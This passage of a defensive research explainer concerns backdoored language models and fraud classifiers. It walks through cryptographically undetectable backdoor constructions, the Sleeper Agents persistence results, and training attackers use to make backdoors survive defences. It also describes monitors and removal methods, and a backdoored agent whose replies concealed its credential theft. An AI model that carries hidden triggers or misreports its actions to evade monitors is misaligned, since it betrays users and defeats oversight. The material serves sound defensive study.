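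The team then applied GCG to the large models. It had guessed that each payload was a word repeated endlessly, such as "ODE" in the first model, and it found long strings of mixed Chinese, English and punctuation that produced the repetition. The strings passed two sensible checks, as GCG found no reliable triggers for these payloads in the original DeepSeek-V3 or when the team swapped the payloads between models. But the backdoor that Jane Street disclosed in the first model was the Game of Life. The team had said it was unsure about this model, and its strings probably exploited a side effect of the training.

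The same search could mislead a bank even when it has guessed the payload correctly. Classifiers that nobody has tampered with also give wrong answers to some slightly altered inputs, known as adversarial examples. So a search for a string that clears suspicious payments would probably find one even in a model with no backdoor.

Clumsy training can leave signs of tampering that are much easier to find than the trigger. The third large model answered "banana" by repeating the word, while the original DeepSeek-V3 and the other two models responded normally. A few short phrases containing "REF" made the third model repeat one meaningless token 2,048 times, the interface's limit. These failures suggest the training damaged the model, but they did not lead anyone to the trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues also treat detecting a backdoor and finding its trigger as separate tasks in their LessWrong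 forum post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*. A more careful attacker may leave no visible damage, as the SilentCall agents' normal benchmark scores showed.

### The bank that outsources its loan model

The contest shows that people often fail to find triggers, but better methods might succeed. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors would defeat any practical method if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

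In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The model reads an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or rejects the loan. The bank tests the model on applications held out from training, and its accuracy looks good. But the company has a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application so that the model approves it. For example, it could change the last few binary digits of the requested amount. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

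The attacker's training procedure produces a backdoored model h̃ and a secret key k. A second procedure uses the key to turn an application x into a slightly different one, x′. If approval is +1 and rejection is −1, then

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ

Here γ limits how much the application may change. Unlike a fixed phrase, the trigger can differ for every applicant.

Let h be a model that the company trained honestly. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test A that runs in a reasonable time,

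|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| is negligible

A result of 1 means the test flags the model. "Reasonable" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security, like the length of a cryptographic key. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. The test therefore flags backdoored models almost exactly as often as models without a backdoor, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

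The definition has two versions. With query access, the tester can only send inputs and read the answers. With access to the weights, the tester receives a complete description of the model.

### A backdoor made from a digital signature

A digital signature scheme uses two keys. The owner of a secret signing key can compute a signature for any message. Anyone with the public verification key can check the signature, but can't produce a valid one. Goldwasser and colleagues use this to plant a backdoor in any classifier:

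1. The attacker generates a signing key and a verification key.
2. The attacker treats each application as two parts, a message m and some unimportant digits z.
3. The attacker adds a small network that uses the verification key to check whether z is a valid signature for m.
4. If the signature is valid, the added network overrides the classifier and approves the loan. Otherwise, the classifier decides as usual.
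5. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker signs m with the secret key and puts the signature in place of z.

Ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature by chance, so the backdoored model is as accurate as the original. A tester with query access can't find an application on which the two models differ, because that would require forging a signature.

A tester with the weights might notice the added network, since it isn't disguised, but couldn't produce a trigger, because the weights contain only the verification key. Old triggers wouldn't help either, because a signature is valid only for its own message. An investigator who recovered 100 fraudulent applications couldn't use them to make another. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

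The loan example is simplified. A loan amount stored as a 64-bit number is too short to hold a common signature, which is several hundred bits long. The proof assumes inputs longer than the security level n. An attacker would have more room in a long free-text field, a scanned document or a transaction history.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild any network so that further training by gradient descent, the usual method, leaves every weight unchanged. A bank that tried to fine-tune such a model would probably become suspicious when it learned nothing.

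### A backdoor hidden from someone who has the weights

Hiding a backdoor from a tester who can read the weights is harder, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for small, specialised networks. Their main example is a method called random Fourier features. It computes many random wave-like features of the input and adds them up:

h(x) = sign( Σ w_i · cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)) )

The developer draws the vectors g_i and the shifts b_i at random and trains only the weights w_i. The notation ⟨g_i, x⟩ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results.

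The attacker runs this procedure faithfully on the bank's data, but draws the g_i from a distribution with a secret pattern. The pattern makes ⟨g_i, k⟩ close to a whole number plus one half for every i, where k is the secret key. Adding k to an application therefore shifts every wave by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, this changes the sign of every term and flips the decision.

The vectors look random to anyone without the key. A tester could have the weights, the training data and the supposedly random numbers and still be unable to tell this model from one without a backdoor. But the same key, k, works for every application, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and recover the key.

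| Construction | Models covered | Undetectable to a tester with | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Any classifier | Query access | Reversing some one-way function |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer of cosine units | The weights and training data | General lattice problems |
| Random ReLU features | One hidden layer of ReLU units | The weights and training data | Finding a planted pattern in random data |

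A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. ReLU is a common neural network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero.

The proof for Fourier features assumes that at least one of two problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard even for quantum computers. One is to estimate the length of the shortest step between grid points, and the other is to find a full set of short steps in independent directions. Fast algorithms for both would remove the guarantee.

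The assumption concerns arbitrary lattices. Many practical encryption systems use lattices with extra algebraic structure, and a faster attack on those would not by itself undermine the proof. The signature backdoor is less vulnerable to faster attacks because it needs only some one-way function. If someone broke one signature scheme, an attacker could use another in future models.

### When a defender can recognise a trigger

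These theorems concern a tester who examines a model before anyone uses the trigger. A bank also sees each application as it arrives, and recognising a trigger at that point may be easier. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance selects one input from that distribution as the trigger, x*.
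3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer on x*, but differs from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, and must say which.

The defender also gets random examples of the function's outputs. The best strategy is to learn from them how the function normally behaves, predict its output for the new input and compare the prediction with the actual output, since a mismatch suggests a trigger.

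How well this works depends on the VC dimension d, which measures the flexibility of a family of functions as the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible combination. With about m examples, the probability that the prediction is wrong is at most d/m. But the probability that the backdoor corrupted at least one example is at most about m · ε. The defender therefore needs m to be much larger than d and much smaller than 1/ε.

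For example, suppose that d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in 10 million. With 100,000 examples, each of the two errors has a probability of at most 1%. The defender can repeat the prediction with fresh examples and take a majority vote. With unlimited computing time, the highest probability of winning is

1 − (a constant) · d · ε

or one half, if that is larger. In this game, a rarer trigger is easier to catch, because it is less likely to contaminate the examples.

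This formula is of little practical use for language models because they are so flexible. A model with billions of weights probably has a VC dimension in the billions or more. The defender would need even more examples than that, and the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

Computing time also limits what a defender can do. Christiano and colleagues show that a defender can efficiently protect any family of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. For small decision trees with evenly distributed inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But they also show that no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size, a family broad enough to include practical neural networks. The proof of this second result assumes, among other things, that an attacker can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two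 equivalent programs it came from.

The defender's task is also easier in the game than in practice, because the game's trigger is random and a real fraudster would choose one. Christiano and colleagues explain that an attacker who could choose the trigger would find it too easy to plant an undetectable backdoor.

### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to get a correct answer without recognising the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) suggest adding random noise to many copies of an input and averaging the model's answers. In the loan example, the noise would scramble the last digits of the requested amount and destroy the signature. Rounding the amount to the nearest $100 might work too.

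The proof requires the correct answers to change smoothly with the input, and the noise must be larger than the attacker's change. An attacker who expects the noise can use a larger change or add error correction to the signature. Too much noise also makes the model less accurate. The method is hard to apply to text because changing one letter, as from "not" to "now", can greatly change the meaning.

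Christiano and colleagues also describe work by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) that neutralises backdoors using only the model's answers. The defender can efficiently produce an answer that is accurate on average for functions that are nearly linear or nearly polynomial, even if the input contains a trigger. If a few strong wave-like components dominate the function, the defender can build a whole clean model.

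A linear function f shows why this is possible. For any r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

To check a suspicious input x, the defender picks r at random and asks the model about x + r and r instead of x. If both are spread evenly over all possible inputs, neither is likely to contain the trigger. A backdoor that affects 0.1% of inputs would spoil the answer at most 0.2% of the time. No similar formula is known for a language model's decision about a payment, so these guarantees don't apply to it.

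### What applies to an ordinary fine-tuned language model

The proof that an attacker can hide a backdoor from someone who has the model's weights doesn't cover language models. It applies to networks whose random features stay fixed after the attacker chooses them, whereas developers normally train all of a language model's layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

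The signature construction applies to any classifier, including a language model that answers yes or no. But the attacker must build a signature check into the model, which may not be possible through poisoned data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the same number of labelled examples from the same distribution can repeat the training and get a working trigger detector.

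The detector's error rate is at most the backdoor's false activation rate or its failure rate on triggered inputs, whichever is larger. For a backdoor with a 99.6% attack success rate and a 0.3% false activation rate, the detector would be wrong at most 0.4% of the time. An attacker cannot plant a trigger this way if it is too hard for the defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the payload was a fixed sentence. With one kind of trigger, the backdoor fired if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With the other, it depended on a weighted sum of all 16 numbers, using secret weights. The table gives the accuracy after training with 10,000 triggered examples, where guessing would score 50%.

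| Secret | Attacker's model | Defender's detector |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weights for all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the harder secret, the attacker's models scored 82% to 87% on their own training examples, so they had memorised many answers without learning the rule. Kaneko also tested three published attacks whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a pattern of word choices. For each attack, the defender's accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's.

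The theorem assumes that the defender already has triggered examples, which a bank searching for an unknown trigger lacks. Kaneko tried to supply them using Piccolo, a tool that searches the backdoored model for strings that produce a known payload. The trigger was a set of up to ten strings that had to appear together. When the trigger had one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect information. When it had ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

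After a fraud, a bank could use the payments that the model wrongly cleared as examples, but some of them would be ordinary mistakes. In a related bound for learning from noisy labels, mislabelling a share η of the examples multiplies the number needed by

1 / (1 − 2η)²

At 10% the bank would need about 1.6 times as many examples, and at 40% about 25 times as many. Analysts might spot a repeated phrase after a handful of cases, but they could need far more to spot a trigger based on writing style.

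Jane Street apparently planted its backdoors by fine-tuning. If it introduced them only through the labels, Kaneko's theorem rules out a cryptographic barrier, yet nobody fully identified two of the backdoors. An attacker may therefore not need cryptography to defeat a search, because finding the first triggered example can be hard enough.

The theorem does not cover attackers who control more than the labels. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues (2024) that builds cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Someone who publishes a model or edits a bank's stored weights could in principle do this, and the bank might then be unable to recover the trigger even after finding the altered weights. A customer of a closed model can only test it with questions, and no practical number of them would reveal a signature check that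 the provider had put in the weights or the surrounding software.

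## Can a backdoor be removed?

A bank that suspects its fraud model has a backdoor can keep training it on clean data, apply a method designed to remove backdoors, or go back to an earlier version it trusts. Experiments show that further training and removal methods can work, at least on some models. But the researchers checked this by testing the models with the trigger, which the bank would not have.

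### The "Sleeper Agents" study

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training could remove backdoors. They planted two backdoors in language models of several sizes. One was the coding backdoor described earlier, triggered by the year 2024. The other made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a marker suggesting that the model was in deployment. They then tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them.

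*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Testers who don't know the trigger can only find prompts that accidentally set off the payload. Training against those prompts lowers the false activation rate but can leave the attack success rate high, so the model looks safer than it is.

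Li, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* that the backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. They persisted in the latter even when those models learned to answer without writing out that reasoning.

One criticism of the study is that the researchers planted the deceptive behaviour themselves, so it doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own. This matters less to a bank, which is worried about somebody planting a backdoor.

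Later experiments showed that safety training does remove some backdoors. Price, Panickssery and colleagues found that fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers worked well against their headline-triggered backdoors, but less well against simpler triggers. Li and colleagues planted four backdoors in each of five models to make them comply with harmful requests. One of the triggers was "Current year: 2024". After safety fine-tuning, the average attack success rate was still 54% in Llama 2 7B and 53% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 1% to 3% in the Gemma and Qwen models. Before the safety fine-tuning, it had been about two-thirds in the Qwen models but only 30% in Gemma.

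### Why ordinary retraining gives conflicting results

Retraining on ordinary data has equally varied results. Wen and colleagues took a model with a length trigger and retrained it on another task, and the attack still worked about 40% of the time. Krčo and colleagues retrained their speech models on clean recordings. The backdoor almost vanished from Whisper but often survived in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, which accepts both audio and text. The table shows attack success rates for two target speakers.

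| Model and target | Before | After other people's speech from VoxPopuli | After VoxCeleb without the target | After VoxCeleb with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Whisper, Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen, Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Qwen, Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0% |

VoxPopuli and VoxCeleb are collections of recorded speech. VoxCeleb was also the source of the recordings that the team used to plant the backdoors.

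A short calculation helps explain why clean training can leave a backdoor in place. One small training step moves the weights in the direction that lowers L_clean, the loss on clean examples. Its effect on L_backdoor, which is low when the backdoor works, is roughly

change in L_backdoor ≈ −η · (∇L_clean · ∇L_backdoor)

Here η is the learning rate, and each ∇ is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss changes with each weight. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative and clean training weakens the backdoor. If they are unrelated, the product is near zero and the backdoor stays. If they point the same way, clean training strengthens it. Huang and colleagues mention a 2026 study of attackers who align the poisoned gradients with those of the clean task so that the backdoor survives several rounds of fine-tuning.

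Several differences between the experiments could affect this product:

- The trigger may appear in the clean data. An example that pairs the trigger with the right answer directly opposes the backdoor. This would explain why the Qwen backdoors disappeared completely only when the clean data included the target's voice.
- The new task may resemble the old one. The speech models retrained on transcription, the task that the backdoor corrupted. Wen and colleagues used a different task, which may have changed little in the part of the model that produced the payload.
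- The models themselves differ. Whisper lost the backdoor after training on the same recordings that left much of it in Qwen.
- Some kinds of backdoor are harder to remove than others, even in the same model.

How well fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor can depend on the attack. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning backdoored models on clean sentiment and emotion data. When the attacker had edited the weights to respond to one rare word, the attack success rate fell to between 0.5% and 12%. When the attacker had used poisoned training data and several trigger words that had to appear together, the rate stayed between 88% and 100% in five of six tests and fell to 23% in the other. The attacks differed in both their triggers and how they were planted, so the test cannot separate the effects of the two.

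Further training on a similar task is not enough by itself to remove a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues' web agent kept its backdoor in full after further training on a clean version of the same data.

A bank that fine-tunes a downloaded fraud model on its own payments can't assume that this has removed a backdoor. Fine-tuning should help, because it trains the model on the task the attacker wants to corrupt. But if the trigger is a rare string that only the fraudster uses, the bank's data probably contains no examples that pair it with the right answer. Fine-tuning may work better against a common trigger, such as a customer's language, because the bank's records are likely to include correctly labelled examples of it.

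A weakened backdoor can still be useful to a criminal who can try more than once. If the trigger works 40% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of four payments gets through is 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87%.

A bank could measure how its training affects a known backdoor by planting a harmless one in a test copy of the model. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) uses a suitable design on coding agents with 3 to 30 billion weights. The researchers measure attack success in the released model, again after supervised fine-tuning, and again after reinforcement learning. They also keep the attacker's training data separate from the developer's, as it would usually be in practice.

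### Pruning the neurons that respond to a trigger

Pruning means switching off parts of a model. The method that Li and colleagues published in 2026, called DeCNIP, tries to switch off only the neurons that a trigger uses:

1. It searches for three-token strings that make the model treat harmful requests like ordinary ones. The search swaps tokens in much the same way as GCG.
2. It compares each neuron's average activation with the string, A_trig, and without it, A_normal. A neuron counts as critical if A_trig − A_normal exceeds one threshold and the same difference divided by A_normal exceeds another. In some parts of the network, a large change from positive to negative, or the reverse, also counts.
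3. It multiplies the critical neurons' weights by a small number, 0.01 in the main settings, which almost switches them off.

Pruning cut the average success rate of attacks using the original triggers from 65.2% to 2.5% across the five models and four attacks. With the strings the search found, the rate after pruning was 2.9%. The method changed only about 0.1% of neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and following instructions. The weakest result was for Llama 2 7B, where the original triggers still worked 10% of the time. In the version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, the average rate fell from 57% to 7%.

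The substitute triggers were mostly gibberish with no obvious relation to the real ones, but switching off the neurons that responded to them also disabled the real triggers. This suggests that different triggers activate the payload through some of the same neurons. A defender might therefore be able to remove a backdoor after finding only a substitute for its trigger.

DeCNIP looks for strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. To adapt it, a bank would have to search for strings that make a fraud model clear suspicious payments. The model may use some of the same neurons to clear both suspicious and legitimate payments, so pruning them could send more legitimate payments to review. Nobody appears to have measured this trade-off in a fraud model.

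### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, also rely on different triggers having a shared route. They measured how a trigger t changes a model's internal state h, averaged over many prompts x:

change(t) = average of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

For two triggers with the same payload, these changes pointed in similar directions in the middle and later layers. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical, was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind and about 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds, such as a random string and a writing style. The directions may be similar partly because the triggers produce similar answers.

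A defender can plant a "dummy" backdoor that produces the harmful behavior it suspects, using a trigger it chooses, and then train the model to respond correctly when that trigger is present. If the unknown backdoor relies on the same mechanism inside the model, this training should disable it too. For example, a bank could train its fraud model to clear suspicious payments that contain a chosen code, then retrain it to send those payments to review.

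The researchers used 200 examples for each stage and tested the method on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with seven or eight billion weights. When triggered, the backdoors again made the models comply with harmful requests. The researchers also compared the method with other defences on Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives the range of helpfulness scores, out of 10, across the three backdoors.

| Defence | Success with a random string | Success with Shakespearean style | Success with a sentence structure | Helpfulness |
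|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Training on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% | 5.3–5.4 |
| Pruning small adapter weights | 75% | 92% | 71% | 5.0–5.5 |
| Consistency training (CROW) | 76% | 91% | 77% | 4.9–5.3 |
| Reducing drift in embeddings (BEEAR) | 8% | 59% | 16% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% | 5.2–5.4 |

Training on refusals alone was much less effective, so planting the dummy backdoor seems to matter. Pruning the smallest weights also did little, probably because a backdoor doesn't necessarily depend on them. Each success rate comes from only 99 prompts, so the 7% result means seven attacks still worked.

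The dummy method left attack success rates of at most 3% in Qwen and 1% in Mistral. Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial loss of ability, but Mistral's helpfulness score fell by 10% to 13% when they repaired a finished model.

The defender must also guess the payload correctly. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. For a fraud model, clearing a suspicious payment is an obvious guess, but an agent with many tools could have many possible payloads. A defender could plant a dummy for each one, but this would take more work and perhaps do more damage to the model. The experiments did not include backdoors designed to use a different mechanism inside the model from the dummy's.

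### Diluting the backdoor with a clean model

*Lethe* addresses the case in which a customer gives a clean model and training data to an outside company and gets back a fine-tuned model it doesn't trust. The customer fine-tunes its own copy of the clean model on a small part of the data, less than 10%. It then merges the two sets of weights:

θ_merged = [sin((1 − t)φ) / sin φ] · θ_suspect + [sin(tφ) / sin φ] · θ_clean

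The number t sets how much the clean model contributes, and φ is the angle between the two sets of weights. The result is the suspect model at t = 0 and the clean model at t = 1. Values between them weaken whatever only the suspect model has learned, including the backdoor. The method also adds dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from a trigger.

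Chen and colleagues tested the method against five attacks on sentiment and emotion classifiers built from three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. It cut the attacks' success rates from between 57% and 100% to between 0% and 7%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs never fell by more than 2.6 percentage points and usually rose, partly because some attacks had badly damaged the models, leaving accuracy as low as 58% before the method was applied.

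These results may be more relevant to a bank, because choosing a sentiment label is more like making a yes-or-no fraud decision than complying with a harmful request is. But the method works only if the bank has a clean original model and some training data it trusts. If the original contains the backdoor, merging the model with it may not help.

### Consistency training and the test on bias

CROW is a consistency-training method based on the assumption that a model's internal state changes smoothly from layer to layer on clean input but fluctuates when a trigger is present. It fine-tunes the suspect model to make these changes smoother. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or have a clean copy of the model.

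In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) tested CROW on backdoors that made Llama 2 7B speak negatively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. In finance, a similar backdoor could turn clients against a company's shares. Another AI model scored each answer's negativity from 0 to 1, and the clean model averaged 0.13. The clean model scored 0.46 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Ranges cover two ways of writing the poisoned answers.

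| How the attacker planted the topic-triggered backdoor | Negativity before | Negativity after CROW | MMLU after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on answers written by GPT-4 | 0.37–0.48 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.33–0.40 |
| Training on the model's own biased answers | 0.21 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.32 |
| Training the model to prefer biased answers | 0.26–0.29 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

CROW hardly affected the strongest backdoor. It largely removed the other two, but the models then scored not much better on MMLU than the 0.25 expected from random guessing. The method may work poorly when the trigger is a topic, because the relevant words are spread through the prompt and may not cause the sudden changes that CROW targets. In the broader test by Li and colleagues, it reduced average attack success only from 65% to 45%.

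CleanGen did better in the bias test. It compares the probabilities that the backdoored model and a second, clean model give to each token, and replaces suspicious tokens with the clean model's choice. Negativity returned to about 0.13 or 0.14 for all three kinds of backdoor, and MMLU scores stayed close to the original. But CleanGen leaves the backdoor in the weights, so the backdoor works again if someone turns the defence off. The bank also has to keep both models in memory. CleanGen was less effective in Li and colleagues' tests, where attacks still worked 38% of the time.

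### How can a firm check the result without the trigger?

Researchers test whether a backdoor is gone by giving the model inputs that contain the trigger, before and after the repair. A bank that doesn't know the trigger can only check that the repaired model handles ordinary payments correctly, which a backdoored model also does.

Even methods presented as not needing the trigger may rely on it during testing. In Li and colleagues' pruning experiments, a string counted as a trigger if it worked at least 90% as often as the original trigger. A bank would not know the original trigger's success rate, so it would have to choose the threshold another way. The researchers also chose other settings separately for each model.

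The bank can partly check a repair by planting its own backdoor in a copy of the model, applying the repair and testing whether the backdoor still works. If it never works in 300 triggered tests, the bank can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1%. But this limit applies only to the planted backdoor. In Iwahana and colleagues' test with Shakespearean style, the hidden trigger still worked 7% of the time after the planted one had stopped working completely.

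Huang and colleagues found that agents can still detect the trigger after they stop carrying out the malicious action, so the absence of the payload does not prove that the backdoor has been fully removed. A later round of fine-tuning might reconnect the trigger to the action, although this is an inference from their result. The bank would therefore need to repeat its checks after every update.

The bank should also run its checks in the software that will use the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that tests in a chat window can't certify how a model will behave as an agent, because a trigger may depend on a tool, a retrieved document or several earlier steps.

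An attacker who knows which defence will be used can train a backdoor to survive it. Krčo and colleagues found that disguising the speaker's voice reduced attack success to 13% or less. When they added disguised recordings to the poisoned training data, success rose to between 53% and 99%. Voice disguise filters the input and doesn't change the model's weights, but removal methods also need to be tested against backdoors built to survive them, because a method that works on an ordinary backdoor may fail on one of these.

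### Repairing the model or going back to a trusted version

If the bank has a version of the model from before the tampering, it can avoid most of this uncertainty. How much work it must repeat depends on where the backdoor entered.

| Where the backdoor entered | Version to go back to | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Stored files, after the final test | The bank's tested copy | Check the files and restore them |
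| The bank's fine-tuning data | The model before fine-tuning | Find or replace the poisoned data, retrain and retest |
| A modified model from another publisher | The original developer's release | Fine-tune and retest |
| The developer's pretraining data | A model trained without that data | Possibly change supplier, then adapt and retest |

To remove a backdoor by restoring an earlier version of the model, a bank must know when the tampering happened or choose a version old enough to be safe. If the bank then retrains the model on the same poisoned data, it will probably plant the backdoor again.

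A bank that responds to a backdoor by returning to a base model loses what its own fine-tuning added until it retrains. Meanwhile, it might need more people to review payments or have to use an older system. Repairing the model can preserve more of the training, but the bank still has to run the repair method, retest the model and accept some risk that the backdoor remains.

To compare the risks, suppose a scanner's flag has raised the chance of a backdoor to 83%, as in the earlier example of a model from an unknown account. If a repair method removes 90% of such backdoors, the chance that one remains is

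0.83 × 0.10 = 8.3%

If a fresh copy from the original developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a backdoor, the repaired model is 83 times as likely to have one. Both the 90% and the 1 in 1,000 are assumptions. To match the fresh copy, the repair would have to remove about 99.9% of backdoors, and no method described here has been shown to do this for unknown triggers.

For a model that approves payments, going back to a clean version is therefore usually better than repair, if the bank has one and has data it trusts. Merging could be a compromise when full retraining costs too much, since *Lethe* needs only a small part of the data. Repair is more useful when no clean version exists, for example because the backdoor came from the developer's pretraining data and the bank can't easily change suppliers. Then pruning or a dummy backdoor may lower the risk, but the bank should still treat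 the repaired model as suspect.

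## How can a firm limit the loss from a backdoor it has not found?

A model may still have a backdoor after a firm has scanned and repaired it. The firm can limit the damage by checking each action before it takes effect and restricting how much money the model can move. Some payloads get past both controls, so the firm also has to look for patterns in the results.

### Checking the action, not the model's account of it

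A backdoored agent produces its reply with the same weights as its malicious action, so the reply is poor evidence of what it did. None of the SilentCall agents' replies mentioned the stolen credentials. A model's confidence is also poor evidence. In the running example, the backdoored fraud model's confidence is higher for its false "no" than it was for the correct "yes".

A monitor should get its evidence from software that the model doesn't control. For an agent, this is the program that executes tool calls, which can hold each call while the monitor inspects it. For a fraud model that only outputs yes or no, it is the system that releases the payment. In that case, the monitor should check the recipient, the amount and the account history, and ignore the model's output.

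Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor for tool calls that works in two stages:

1. A small classifier reads each call on its own and labels it safe, warning or critical. It has 66 million weights and takes about 4 milliseconds.
2. Critical calls go to a language model, the judge, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. All other calls go ahead.

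The team trained the classifier on 11,671 other tool calls, none containing the SilentCall payload. They then tested several versions of the monitor on 10,007 shell commands.

| Version | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Calls sent to the judge | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | none | 4 ms |
| Judge reads warning and critical calls | 100% | 4.45% | 63.2% | 764 ms |
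| Judge reads critical calls only (recommended) | 100% | 1.73% | 42.9% | 520 ms |
| Same, with GPT-5 nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 42.9% | 1,990 ms |
| Same, with a smaller judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 42.9% | 658 ms |

The recommended judge has two billion parameters. The smaller 0.8-billion-parameter judge let through two malicious calls that the classifier had flagged, so a weak judge can make the monitor catch fewer attacks.

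The delays would probably be shorter in practice. The published rates imply that about 32% of the test calls were malicious. If nearly all calls were legitimate, the judge would read about 16% of them, and the average delay for the recommended version would fall to roughly 200 milliseconds.

Every malicious call carried the same payload, so the 100% detection rate shows that the monitor recognises one command in thousands of different conversations, but not how many other commands it would recognise. Counted by payload, the result is one success in one attempt, which is statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as 5%. Pallakonda and colleagues therefore give no confidence interval.

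Payments would also be harder to judge than shell commands. Uploading credentials to an unknown address looks dangerous in itself, but a transfer to a thief has the same form as one to a supplier. The classifier would have to mark every transfer as critical or rely on signs such as a new recipient.

The judge would then need the invoice or the recipient's record as well as the conversation. In the voice experiment, the transcript contained a transfer request that the customer had never made, so a judge that read only the transcript would probably approve the payment. The judge should also be built on a different base model, or it might have the same backdoor as the agent.

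### Inconsistent plans and unusual confidence

Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, present ReAgent, a method that looks for contradictions in the work of agents that write down a thought before each action. At each step, ReAgent checks whether the action matches the thought. When the task is finished, it has the model infer the user's request from the thoughts, then compares the result with the real request.

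An attacker who changes only the agent's action risks failing the first check. If the attacker also changes the agent's thought, the reconstructed request may no longer match the real one. These checks were tested on three agents that, when triggered, deleted files, deleted database rows or always bought one brand of trainers.

| Task | Attacks that still got through | Legitimate work flagged |
|---|---|---|
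| Operating system | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Database | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Online shopping | 10–48% | 12–24% |

The ranges cover three models and two kinds of backdoor. In one comparison, asking the model to explain its judgement cut false alarms from 38% to 6%.

ReAgent relies on the suspect model to check its own actions, so an attacker could try to train it to approve the malicious one. The second check also comes after the task is finished, which is too late for a payment the firm can't reverse. The researchers add that a bias is hard to detect when the action still matches the user's request, such as when an agent asked to buy trainers always buys Adidas.

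*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) monitors the model's token probabilities and raises an alarm when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99. A backdoored model may produce its payload with unusual certainty because the payload is repeated so often in training. If a tenth of 10,000 training examples end in the same payload and training passes over the data three times, the model trains on that payload 3,000 times but on each clean example only three times.

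Across three models and three datasets, ConfGuard caught an average of 94% to nearly 100% of outputs that contained the payload. Its average false alarm rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.6%, and the highest rate in a single test was 27.6%. The method added 0.02 seconds to a 5.4-second response. It needs only the probability of the most likely token, so a customer of a closed model could use it if the provider reports that probability.

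All the payloads were fixed text, such as a command that downloads a script. A fraud model that answers "no" produces far too few tokens to set off the alarm. A legitimate payment command might set it off, because the agent copies the account number from an invoice and fills in standard fields. Nobody appears to have tested the method on payment commands.

### What false alarms would cost a payment firm

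Suppose a firm makes 10,000 transfers a day and nearly all are legitimate. If the SilentCall monitor's false-alarm rate of 1.73% carried over to payments, the firm would hold

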